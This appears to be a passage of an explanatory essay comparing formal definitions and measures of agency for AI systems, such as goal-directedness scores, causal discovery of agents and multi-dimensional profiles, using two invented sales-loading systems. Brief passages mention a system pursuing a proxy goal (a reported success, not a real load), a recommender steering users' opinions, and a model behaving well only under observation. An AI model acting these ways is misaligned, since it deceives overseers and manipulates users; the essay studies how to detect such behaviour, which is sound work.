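Within those assumptions, how the system is built makes no difference. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, could choose strong moves without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. Much the same applies to System M, which writes no reasoning before its tool calls. If tool calls are the outputs under study, M and L have the same policy and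 must get the same probability. A coded copy that matched L's policy would get it too, so this view avoids the objection that ruled out the engineering view as a definition.

Suppose that on each of five unusual nights the agent mixture gives probability 0.6 to what L does and the device mixture gives 0.2. The odds in favour of an agent are then $3^5=243$ to 1. On ordinary nights, both mixtures might predict L almost perfectly, so the odds would barely move.

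### How many bits a goal is worth

MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of how strongly a system pursues its goal, rather than how likely it is to be an agent. MEG measures how much assuming that goal improves predictions of the system's choices over random guessing.

The measure requires a prediction of how a system would behave if it had a given goal. Systems make mistakes, so assuming that they always choose the best option would be too strict. For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues instead predict the most random policy at that level. Randomness means entropy, $-\sum_d \pi(d\mid s)\log\pi(d\mid s)$, where $s$ is what the system observes and $d$ is its choice. The most random policy adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success.

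For a single choice, calculus gives this policy. Hold the expected utility fixed with a multiplier $\beta$ and make the probabilities add up to one with a multiplier $\lambda_s$. At the maximum,

$$-\log\pi(d\mid s)-1+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]-\lambda_s=0,$$

and solving for the probability gives

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

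When $\beta$ is zero, the policy picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, it picks the best option more and more often. The score of an actual policy $\pi$ with $n$ options is then its advantage over chance at the best-fitting $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log_2\frac{1}{n}\right].$$

Suppose that L must either load a file at once or repair it first, and that only one of these serves the goal on any given night. L chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. Give the right choice a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. The best prediction matches the actual frequency, so $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)=0.9$, which makes $\beta=\ln 9\approx 2.2$. The gain over chance is

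$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.763-0.232=0.531\text{ bits per choice.}$$

The gain is 0 for a system that chooses at random and 1 bit for one that always chooses correctly. MacDermott and colleagues work out the case of a mouse that is looking for cheese and chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, which gives a gain of about 0.28 bits. The maximum rises with the number of options or choices, because there is more to predict. A choice among five tools could give a gain of up to $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits.

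A system that chose correctly only 10 per cent of the time would also score 0.53, because reliably avoiding an outcome is as unlikely to happen by accident as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

Under this definition, no behaviour can score above 0 for a reward that is zero everywhere, because $\pi_\beta$ is random for every $\beta$ when all options have the same utility. A system also scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect. However, the definition doesn't exclude the tailored goal, because any system without randomness in its choices gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the investigator define goals over other things, such as the state of the database. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text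 it writes would not be very informative.

The researchers tested the measure in a grid of four rows and ten columns, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes blew it off course. Scores fell towards zero as the researchers made the agent's moves more random. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easy task, such as an ordinary night's sales job, is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

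MEG compares the goal only with chance, not with a mechanism. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating gets the full bit, although a one-line rule predicts its behaviour equally well. P would also score highly over a run of ordinary nights. A high score is good evidence that behaviour is organised around an outcome, but it doesn't meet the requirement that the goal explain more than a mechanism could. *Agents and Devices* is better designed on that point, although its list of devices is hard to choose.

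### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, make the intentional stance precise without relying on prediction. They start from a machine whose inner workings they already know and check whether its states can be consistently described as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden. Each action earns a reward and can change that state, and a sensor reading then gives a clue to the new state.

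The machine has a state $m$, receives an input $i$, moves to a new state $m'$ and gives an output $\omega(m)$ that depends only on its state. An interpretation assigns to each $m$ a belief $\psi(m)$, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden state. It must meet two conditions. After each input, the belief assigned to $m'$ must be the one that Bayes' rule yields from the old belief, the action and the input. And the output must always be the best action given the current belief:

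$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

Biehl and Virgo give an example based on a decision problem from 1978 with two hidden states. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1. Below 0.1188 the machine outputs action 1, and otherwise action 2. Start it at 0.5 and give it input 1. In the decision problem, action 2 from that belief leaves a 0.45 chance that the hidden state is now 1. Input 1 has probability 0.9 in that case and 0.4 in the other, so the belief should become

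$$\frac{0.45\times0.9}{0.45\times0.9+0.55\times0.4}=0.648.$$

The machine's own rule for this case, $\tfrac{9}{5}-\tfrac{72}{5m+60}$, also gives 0.648. The rule has no terms for probability or hidden states, yet a machine following it acts exactly as a rational believer would.

The beliefs need only be consistent, so the machine can count as an agent even if its picture of the world is wrong and it acts badly as a result. The test depends on the machine's internal transitions but not its materials. It also strictly requires exact updating and optimal actions, conditions a language model is unlikely to meet exactly. Biehl and Virgo present their definition only as one precise example and leave realistic agents for later work.

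The test is strict, but it still admits trivial cases. Any machine without randomness, such as a music box, passes under an interpretation in which the hidden state is an exact copy of the machine's own state, the machine is certain of that hidden state, and it is rewarded for whatever output it gives in each state. Its beliefs then update correctly and its actions are optimal. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the machine together with an interpretation, which makes this result less absurd, but we still need a reason to prefer one interpretation over another. One way to provide it is to use prior weights that penalise complicated goals, like those in *Agents and Devices*.

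### Knowing which goals to try

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thinks that the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. People are good at predicting other people and familiar machines because they know roughly what people want and what the machines are for. A neural network with a trillion parameters may be quite different, and a theory of agency should settle whether intuitions about human goals carry over to it. Ngo adds that systems can try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions, so finding their goals requires looking at how they think.

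The formal methods address the second complaint fairly well when mistakes look random. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ allow for imperfect agents, and the triangle still counted as an agent even though it took a roundabout route to the blue balloon. Systematic errors, such as a false belief about where the balloon is, would be harder to tell from a different goal.

The best reply to the main objection is that an investigator can test many goals at once and use the behaviour to choose between them. With $N$ equally weighted goals, the agent mixture always gives the behaviour at least $1/N$ of the probability that the right goal gives it, so not knowing the goal reduces the evidence by at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For a million goals, that is about 20 bits. Compared with random guessing, a system that serves its goal in 90 per cent of two-way choices supplies an average of 0.53 bits per choice,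 so about 38 choices would make up the loss on average. Prior knowledge of the goal reduces the evidence needed, but the investigator can do without most of that knowledge.

An investigator may not need to know the system's final goal either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. Suppose the retailer wants the sales data for a morning report, and L can influence the report only through the database. Someone who has never heard of the report can measure L's goal-directedness towards the database, and the score will be at least as high as it would be for the report.

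This reply works only if the right goal, or something close to it, is on the list. A balloon-seeking triangle would look like a poor agent if nobody had listed balloons. MacDermott and colleagues have a version of MEG that uses a neural network to search a family of goals, but the search can miss the best one, so it gives only a lower bound. The investigator also has to choose what the goals are about. A company might suspect that its content recommender is influencing users' preferences without knowing which preferences to measure. The problem is milder for L because its goal is in its prompt, though it could in principle pursue something else as well. Ngo is therefore right that the investigator still needs some prior knowledge, but that knowledge is in an explicit list that others can criticise and extend.

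More data of the same kind won't distinguish between goals that always lead to the same actions. "Get the sales into the database" and "get the database to report a successful load" fit L equally well on every night when the reports are accurate. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the circumstances that arise, and they suggest that deliberately changing those circumstances might distinguish a true goal from one that only correlates with it. An engineer could make a test database report success while storing nothing, give L a way to count the stored rows, and see whether L stops at the report or tries the load again.

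## The causal view: an agent would act differently if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a test database that falsely reports success changes what one of System L's actions does.

The causal view starts from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe completely, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

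### Causal graphs with a second layer

A causal graph has a point for each thing that can vary, and an arrow from one point to another if changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Its choice to go left or right is $D$, and its new position is $X$. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and otherwise on the left. $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

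$$D\rightarrow X\rightarrow U$$

An experimenter can check the arrows by intervening. If she puts the mouse on the right-hand square, its chance of getting the cheese changes, but the choice it has already made does not. So there is an arrow from $X$ to $U$ but none from $X$ to $D$.

The graph would look the same if the mouse were a clockwork toy that always went right. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues give every point a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which records how that point depends on the points before it. Here $\widetilde X$ is the slipperiness $p$, $\widetilde U$ is the cheese probability $q$, and $\widetilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. For a real mouse, arrows run from $\widetilde X$ and $\widetilde U$ to $\widetilde D$, because the consequences of going left or right shape its decision rule. For the toy, no arrow runs to $\widetilde D$.

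Changing a mechanism is different from moving the mouse once by hand. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference by imagining that the mouse plays many rounds. A change to a mechanism, such as rougher ice, lasts through all the rounds, so the mouse can learn about it and adjust. The experimenter looks at the mouse's decision rule once the learning has settled. The mouse can't learn about a change made in only one round, so its failure to respond would not be evidence either way about whether it is an agent.

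### The mouse, step by step

A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which is 0.70 with the numbers above. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. In general, the advantage of going right is

$$A=(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

so the best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese. The discovery procedure then has three steps.

1. Find the arrows. The experimenter varies one thing at a time, holds the rest fixed and checks what responds. When she lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse learns to go left, so an arrow runs from $\widetilde U$ to $\widetilde D$. When she instead lowers $p$ to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it also learns to go left. That gives an arrow from $\widetilde X$ to $\widetilde D$. Forcing a new decision rule on the mouse changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run back.
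2. Separate ends from means. The experimenter sets $q$ to 0.5, which makes the mouse's position irrelevant to its chance of cheese. Now $A$ is zero whatever the ice is like, and the mouse stops responding to changes in $p$. Position therefore mattered only as a means. The arrow from $\widetilde U$ has nothing beyond $U$ to cut, but it has to pass another check: the response must vanish when the mouse's choice has no effect. Setting $p$ to 0.5 achieves this, and the mouse stops responding to changes in $q$. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks terminal.
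3. Label the points. A terminal arrow starts at the mechanism of a goal and ends at the mechanism of a decision. So $U$ is the goal, $D$ is the decision, and $X$ is neither.

| $p$ | $q$ | Advantage of going right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.40 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.40 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.40 | Left |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | Either |

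Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
- An agent breaks ties in a fixed order. Otherwise the mouse might switch sides for no reason when $A$ is zero, and the experimenter would mistake this for a response.
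- Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make each point depend on its causes in any way she likes.

The first assumption fails when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, because the procedure counts them as one agent. No language model meets the second assumption. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions, under which the procedure finds a decision but may also report one where there is none. The graph must include the goal or a step towards it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the system's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change the variable so that a different policy becomes best, and the system must have some way to respond. An engineer could meet these conditions for L, though the labels would still depend on which variables she put in the graph.

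Running the full procedure on a real system would take a lot of work. zac_kenton (2022), in a forum post also called *Discovering Agents*, guessed that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, but that counts only the pairs to check. For each pair, the published procedure also goes through every setting of the other variables, so ten yes-or-no variables could require $90\times2^8=23{,}040$ comparisons. Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, replied there that the procedure's main value is to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant. For the sales job, one well-chosen change may be informative enough.

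### Two systems with the same record

L's loading tool might have two modes, where mode 1 loads files into the live database and mode 2 loads them into a test copy. For a year, L uses mode 1 every night, and so does a simple script that makes the same calls. Then a software update swaps the modes. The script keeps using mode 1, so the sales go into the test copy. L also starts with mode 1, but it reads the tool's reply, which names the test copy, and loads the file again in mode 2.

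Given only the year's record, the methods in *Agents and Devices* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* must score the two systems equally. Kenton and colleagues argue that the first method may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it uses only a system's actual behavior. They also argue that it works poorly for very simple choices. A record of "left" or "right" is already so short that no goal can shorten it. The causal view can still apply to such a record, because even a single two-way choice can change when its effects change.

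Someone who favours the predictive approach could reasonably reply that a good goal explanation should also predict what L does after the update. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition may elaborate on the intentional stance rather than compete with it. But to test that prediction, the observer has to make the change or wait for one, because the year's record doesn't contain it.

The causal view can still be applied without looking inside a system. L and the script always had different policies, but the policies differed only on histories that hadn't yet occurred. If two systems respond identically to every possible history, changing the effects of their actions during a run can't tell them apart. System M therefore adapts wherever L does, even though it writes no reasoning.

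The causal test can also detect influence that nobody intended. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender that maximises predicted clicks, where the predictions come from a model of each user's original opinions. This design was judged safe in an earlier analysis because the recommender seemed to have no incentive to change those opinions. But companies often build such models from past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommendations, the clicks would have been different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

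### When the adaptation has to happen

The definition leaves open how soon a system must adapt. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat already on the wall will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. If its designers had known about the change, though, they would have built it differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

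They treat reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, the same way. Most programs trained like this would change their policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. The training process adapts, but the finished program generally does not, because its policy is fixed once training stops.

An example in an appendix to *Discovering Agents* suggests that this does not rule out L, whose weights stay the same throughout a run. In the example, a bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Its code doesn't change between rounds, but its choice in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. The discovery procedure labels that choice a decision and the payoff a goal.

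Fixed code or weights can therefore belong to a system that adapts. To see how, let $\pi$ be a system's policy, as before. After a history $h$, the rule that the system follows from then on is

$$\pi_h(a\mid h')=\pi(a\mid h,h'),$$

where $h'$ is whatever happens next. For a simple thermostat, $\pi_h$ is the same after every history. For the bandit algorithm, $\pi$ never changes but $\pi_h$ does, as evidence about the payoffs comes in. L resembles the bandit algorithm in this respect, because the scaffold adds each result to the prompt and the model's next output depends on it.

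So the paper allows adaptation at any time, as long as the system includes whatever does the adapting. A system that adapts during use can be an agent by itself. If it changes only when somebody redesigns or retrains it, the agent is the larger system that includes the redesign or retraining process. In the forum discussion, Everitt said he was interested in "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training.

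The difference matters for L when the company moves its sales files to a new server and leaves only a note with the new address in the old folder. L lists the old folder, reads the note, writes a script to fetch the file and loads it. Opening the old folder no longer leads to the sales file, and L has found another way within one run. If adapting during use is enough, L is an agent with respect to this change. If the adaptation had to come through new training, only L together with its training process would qualify, and the night's events would not be evidence for or against that.

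But L's adaptation doesn't last. At 2 a.m. the next day, it starts again from the original prompt and looks in the old folder. Unless it keeps notes between runs, it will have to find the new address every night. An observer will therefore see L adapt if they count each tool call as a round, but not if they count each night as one, because L makes the same first move every night.

How well language models learn the effects of their actions within a run is an empirical question. In a follow-up essay on causality and agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's classification of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They put language models in the last and highest group because the models can learn new things from a prompt and learn a great deal from people during training.

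*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in a simulated laboratory. A language-model agent received some measurements and could experiment on one crystal, then had to predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that followed the same mechanism. Each trial used a new, randomly generated mechanism, so the agent couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. Agents recovered the mechanism more accurately when they combined existing measurements with experiments, but even strong agents had difficulty using experiments alone. They often stopped too early, though a consistency check helped. The researchers scored the prediction separately from the recovered mechanism, because an agent can get the answer right without understanding what produced it. L could likewise get the file loaded after a change while misunderstanding what had changed.

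Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that developers shouldn't presume that systems built on language models can keep coherent goals or adapt across contexts. Their paper predates today's models, but the advice still applies. L's loop makes adaptation possible, but an engineer has to test whether L adapts to a particular change.

### Why a workflow adapts through its developer

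When the files move to the new server, P opens the old folder, doesn't find yesterday's file, messages the engineer and stops. It does the same the next night. Eventually the developer changes the address in the code, and P works again. The developer and P together have adapted to the new server, just as a designer and a thermostat together could adapt to a heater that cools.

The developer also passes the check for acting on consequences. If the company had closed the sales database, so that P could have no effect there, the developer would have no reason to update the address. The developer changes P's code when the server changes because they expect the new code to load the sales.

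Almost any designed object would have been different if its designers had faced different circumstances, so this test may seem to find agents too easily. Everitt extended the point to spinal reflexes, which would be different if humans had evolved in another world. P and L both belong to larger systems that adapt, since L's developers would also have to step in if the new server required a password L didn't have. The two differ in how much they can adapt without their developers. L can still find the new server while its developers are asleep, whereas P has to wait for its developers to act.

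A further question is whether the developer and P form a single agent or are a person using a tool. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that none of the recent formal definitions of agents, including Kenton and colleagues', covers collective agents. It proposes counting a group as a collective agent if treating it as one helps predict the group's behaviour. The goal of getting the sales into the database helps predict what the developer and P will do over several weeks, though most of the prediction is about the developer.

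### Does error handling count?

P sometimes changes its behaviour. For example, it alerts the engineer when a load fails. If the database team renames the "customer_id" column to "client_id", P can still complete the job, because it gives its model the current headings and the model will probably match them correctly. A strict reader could say that P has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, since loading a column called "customer_id" used to work and now doesn't.

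One answer is to check whether P's response depends on its usefulness. If the engineer disables loading, P will still match the column names, because its code calls the model regardless. It will also keep sending alerts if the company redirects them to a mailbox that nobody reads. These responses were useful in the circumstances its programmer expected, but P continues them even when they achieve nothing, so under the discovery procedure they aren't P's decisions. L might fail the same check, for example by renaming columns after learning that it can't load anything that night.

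A more general answer is to test a wide range of changes. Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no label, but MacDermott and colleagues describe adaptation as a matter of degree in their essay. It depends partly on how quickly and effectively a system responds, and the range of changes it copes with measures its robustness. One measure of effectiveness is regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the system's own:

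$$r_i=V_i^*-V_i.$$

Here $V_i$ is the probability that, after change $i$, the system loads the sales by 6 a.m. without human help, and $V_i^*$ is the highest probability that any system with the same tools could achieve. Some invented figures show why the range matters.

| Change | Best possible | P | L | P's regret | L's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database renames a column | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
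| The files move to a new server | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| The shops never send their sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the engineer tests only the renamed column, P and L look equally adaptable. If the engineer also tests the new server, P's worst regret rises to 0.95 and L's to only 0.15. The missing sales don't count against either system, because no system could have loaded them.

P's developer could add a branch that looks for a note in the old folder and follows the address in it. P would then pass that test without any help from the developer, and it would be slightly more adaptable than before. If the developer knows the list of tests in advance, P could pass all of them this way. The engineer therefore needs to choose changes that P's developer hasn't prepared for, and to avoid any that L's developers may have covered in its prompt or training. *Robust agents learn causal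 world models* (2024) links adapting well across many changes to having learned a causal model, so testing a wide range of changes also gives evidence about whether a system contains one.

The engineer can change the goal as well as the surroundings. If the company wants the file of returned goods loaded instead of the sales file, a new sentence in L's prompt may be enough, while P needs new code. MacDermott and colleagues call the ability to be redirected to a new goal retargetability. They treat it separately from robustness because a system could overcome many obstacles to one goal and still be unable to pursue another.

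## The view that agency is a profile of several properties

Some philosophers and AI researchers treat agency as a profile, rating a system on several properties without adding up the ratings. They do this because there may be no good answer to whether a robust system with only one possible goal has more agency than a retargetable one that gives up at the first obstacle.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that a single threshold tells us too little wherever it is set. A threshold that admits every animal and nearly every AI system can't describe how a bacterium differs from a cat, and neither can one that admits only humans. Different purposes also call for different properties. Someone who worries that an AI system might accumulate power should ask whether it can plan far ahead and act without human help. Whether a system matters morally for its own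 sake may depend more on whether it can reflect on its interests and endorse them.

### Dung's five dimensions

| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation | Chooses actions by what they lead to and what that is worth |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without anyone prompting it | Also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
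| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment under human supervision | Acts on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs | Can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

The lower level of goal-directedness is Dennett's test. A pocket calculator fails it, since there is no state it keeps seeking out, but a chess program passes. At the higher level, the system must represent what an action leads to separately from what the outcome is worth, and combine the two:

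$$V(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,v(o).$$

Here $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $v(o)$ is the value of that outcome. A system that acts from habit stores only a value for each action, learned from past results. Psychologists distinguish the two by making an outcome worthless. Suppose a rat presses a lever that delivers food with probability 0.8, and the food has a value of 1. Both methods then give the lever a value of 0.8. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unappealing to the rat, so its value falls to 0. A rat that calculates $V$ now gets 0 and stops pressing at the next opportunity, while a rat that acts from habit still has 0.8 stored and keeps pressing until experience lowers that value.

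Kenton and colleagues' procedure wouldn't distinguish between these two rats, because their experimenter waits for the learning to settle before checking the decision rule. An engineer could try the quicker test on System L by leaving a note beside the sales file saying that its figures are invented. P would load the file anyway. L would pass if it read the note and didn't load the file on the first night.

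In Dung's sense, autonomy is the ability to start acting without outside prompting, which is different from permission to work unsupervised. Animals and many video-game characters start by themselves, whereas televisions and chatbots do nothing until somebody switches them on or prompts them. Cats reach a higher level of autonomy because they also pick up new habits and preferences during their lives.

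Dung considers autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the rest. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lacks efficacy but scores highly on everything else. Dung thinks all four presuppose a fifth property, goal-directedness. A robot that picks its movements at random may start by itself and push things around, but it has no goal, so Dung doesn't count it as an agent.

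### Other lists of properties

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also decline to give a yes-or-no definition, because different disciplines mean different things by the word. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
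- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its makers have designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

They illustrate this with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic.

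Dung takes planning and efficacy from this list but has no separate dimension for underspecification, although underspecification distinguishes P from L most clearly. P's programmer specified every step, while L's prompt gives little more than the result the company wants. Chan and colleagues leave out autonomy because it combines things they want to separate. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, and Chan and colleagues say that such robots don't have agency.

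Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, describe each agent as a point in a space with seven dimensions. The dimensions are the capacities to represent the surroundings and the available options, have goals, attach expected values to options, choose between them, plan and monitor progress, learn when results differ from expectations, and do all this without outside control. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan, so its overall profile is low. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts up now and then to check for dust also has a low overall profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent of a limited kind.

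Other researchers choose different properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and don't require humanlike mental states. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) includes social agency, such as contacting people unprompted, and creative agency, such as publishing original work. A companion chatbot could score well on these two, while L would probably score zero. A system's profile therefore depends on who chose the properties and for what purpose.

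### Measuring agency apart from intelligence

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to be able to limit the agency of even highly capable systems. They object that most tests of AI agents measure things like task completion, which reflects intelligence as well as agency. They propose measuring agency on three dimensions instead. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after a setback, changing its strategy if necessary.

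They would measure all three inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers so that it predicts some property. Earlier researchers had used probes to read and adjust a chatbot's internal picture of its user, such as the user's age and education. Boddy and Joseph would fit probes to examples of each dimension, then use them to adjust the model as it runs:

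$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha_d\,v_{d,\ell}.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ of the model, $v_{d,\ell}$ is the direction for dimension $d$, and $\alpha_d$ sets how far to push the activations in that direction. An operator would choose a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and the software would adjust $\alpha_d$ until the probe's reading matched the target. Boddy and Joseph report no measurements and say that the approach still needs testing. Dung suggests a test for each of his dimensions but doesn't run the tests, and instead assigns levels by argument.

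Probes might catch a model that behaves well only under observation, which is Boddy and Joseph's main reason for using them. But somebody has to decide which training examples show persistence, presumably by behaviour. Probes also miss the scaffold. If L's scaffold waited for the engineer's approval before every database load, L would operate less independently, though the model's activations up to that point could be the same. The separation from intelligence isn't complete either, because it takes some intelligence to make reasonable assumptions or find another strategy.

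### Which dimensions behaviour can settle

An observer can judge efficacy and the lower level of goal-directedness entirely at the functional level, from what the system changes, whether a person has to step in, and how it responds to disturbances. The observer can also judge at this level whether the system starts unprompted, after deciding whether the 2 a.m. timer is part of it. Boddy and Joseph's dimensions belong at the functional level too, because they are defined by behaviour, although Boddy and Joseph would measure them inside the model. Goal-directed control, the higher level of goal-directedness, belongs there only partly. Dung defines it by what a system represents and calculates, but the test with the worthless outcome gives behavioural evidence of it.

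Underspecification, Dung's higher level of autonomy and his planning dimension all depend partly on how a system acquired its behavior. A copy hand-coded to have exactly L's policy would score lower than L on all three, because programmers wrote every step. It would score zero on planning, because Dung counts sensitivity to useful intermediate steps only if the system has learned it. This fits poorly with his claim that all five dimensions are neutral about a system's origin. However, Dung requires learning because he thinks planning contributes to agency only if it is flexible. An investigator could test for flexibility directly by changing the circumstances, regardless of how the system acquired it.

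Acting for reasons is the hardest property to judge. Dung considers an argument that some reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons, because they choose actions by representing the consequences. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain may calculate the results of possible movements, but the person can't reflect on those calculations, so they hardly seem to be the person's own reasons.

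Dung thinks a system owns its reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in other ways. On the account he adopts, beliefs are states that carry information separately from the system's goals. They have some internal structure, combine with one another and with different goals, and change in response to evidence.

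Some of these properties show up in behaviour. Suppose L learns during a run that the sales files are on a new server, and the engineer then asks for the returned-goods file instead. If L looks on the new server for that file too, it has combined old information with a new goal. Reflection is harder to detect. L may write that it will reorder the dates because the database rejected them, while system M makes the same tool call without writing anything. But L's sentence could accompany the call without being the reason for it.

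Dung suggests that understanding a system's behaviour well, and perhaps its algorithms too, may suffice to rate its intentionality. If the algorithms are needed, the functional level alone is not enough. Some philosophers would also require conscious experience. Dung assumes that acting for reasons doesn't require it but acknowledges that this is controversial.

### The profiles of P and L

The ratings below are illustrative. They apply Dung's definitions to two invented systems.

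| Dimension | P | L |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Lower level at most, because a short list of steps predicts its behaviour just as well | Lower level, or higher if it ignores the worthless file |
| Autonomy | Lower level, if the timer is part of P | Lower level, if the timer is part of L, with some features of the higher |
| Efficacy | Lower level | Lower level |
| Planning | None | At least the lower level |
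| Intentionality | None | Unsettled |

Dung allows us to say that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule L has more agency than P, and we don't have to weight the dimensions. The rule doesn't rank L against the robot vacuum cleaner, which acts on the physical world unaided but probably plans less.

If P isn't goal-directed at all, Dung has to give it zero on every dimension, because he holds that the other dimensions require goal-directedness. Zero seems too low for efficacy, since P changes the database every night without anyone's help.

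### How much is enough

A profile doesn't show where agency begins. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which catalogues agentic AI systems, adopts the list from Chan and colleagues and looks for a combination of the properties "to some significant degree", which leaves a lot to the compilers' judgement. Dung says that a system without even the lower level of goal-directedness is not an agent, but every bacterium meets that minimum. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) says that a system isn't an agent, however capable it is, unless it has at least some perception, intent, weighing of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. Ferreira also rejects the idea that agency is a sum of components, because a system can have a model, memory, tools and goals without organising them into directed behaviour.

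A better reply is that the cut-off should depend on the decision someone has to make. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure should have low preference rigidity and little independence but high goal persistence, so that it is reliable. A research assistant could have more independence. A regulator could set limits like these for each dimension without settling how much agency makes something an agent.

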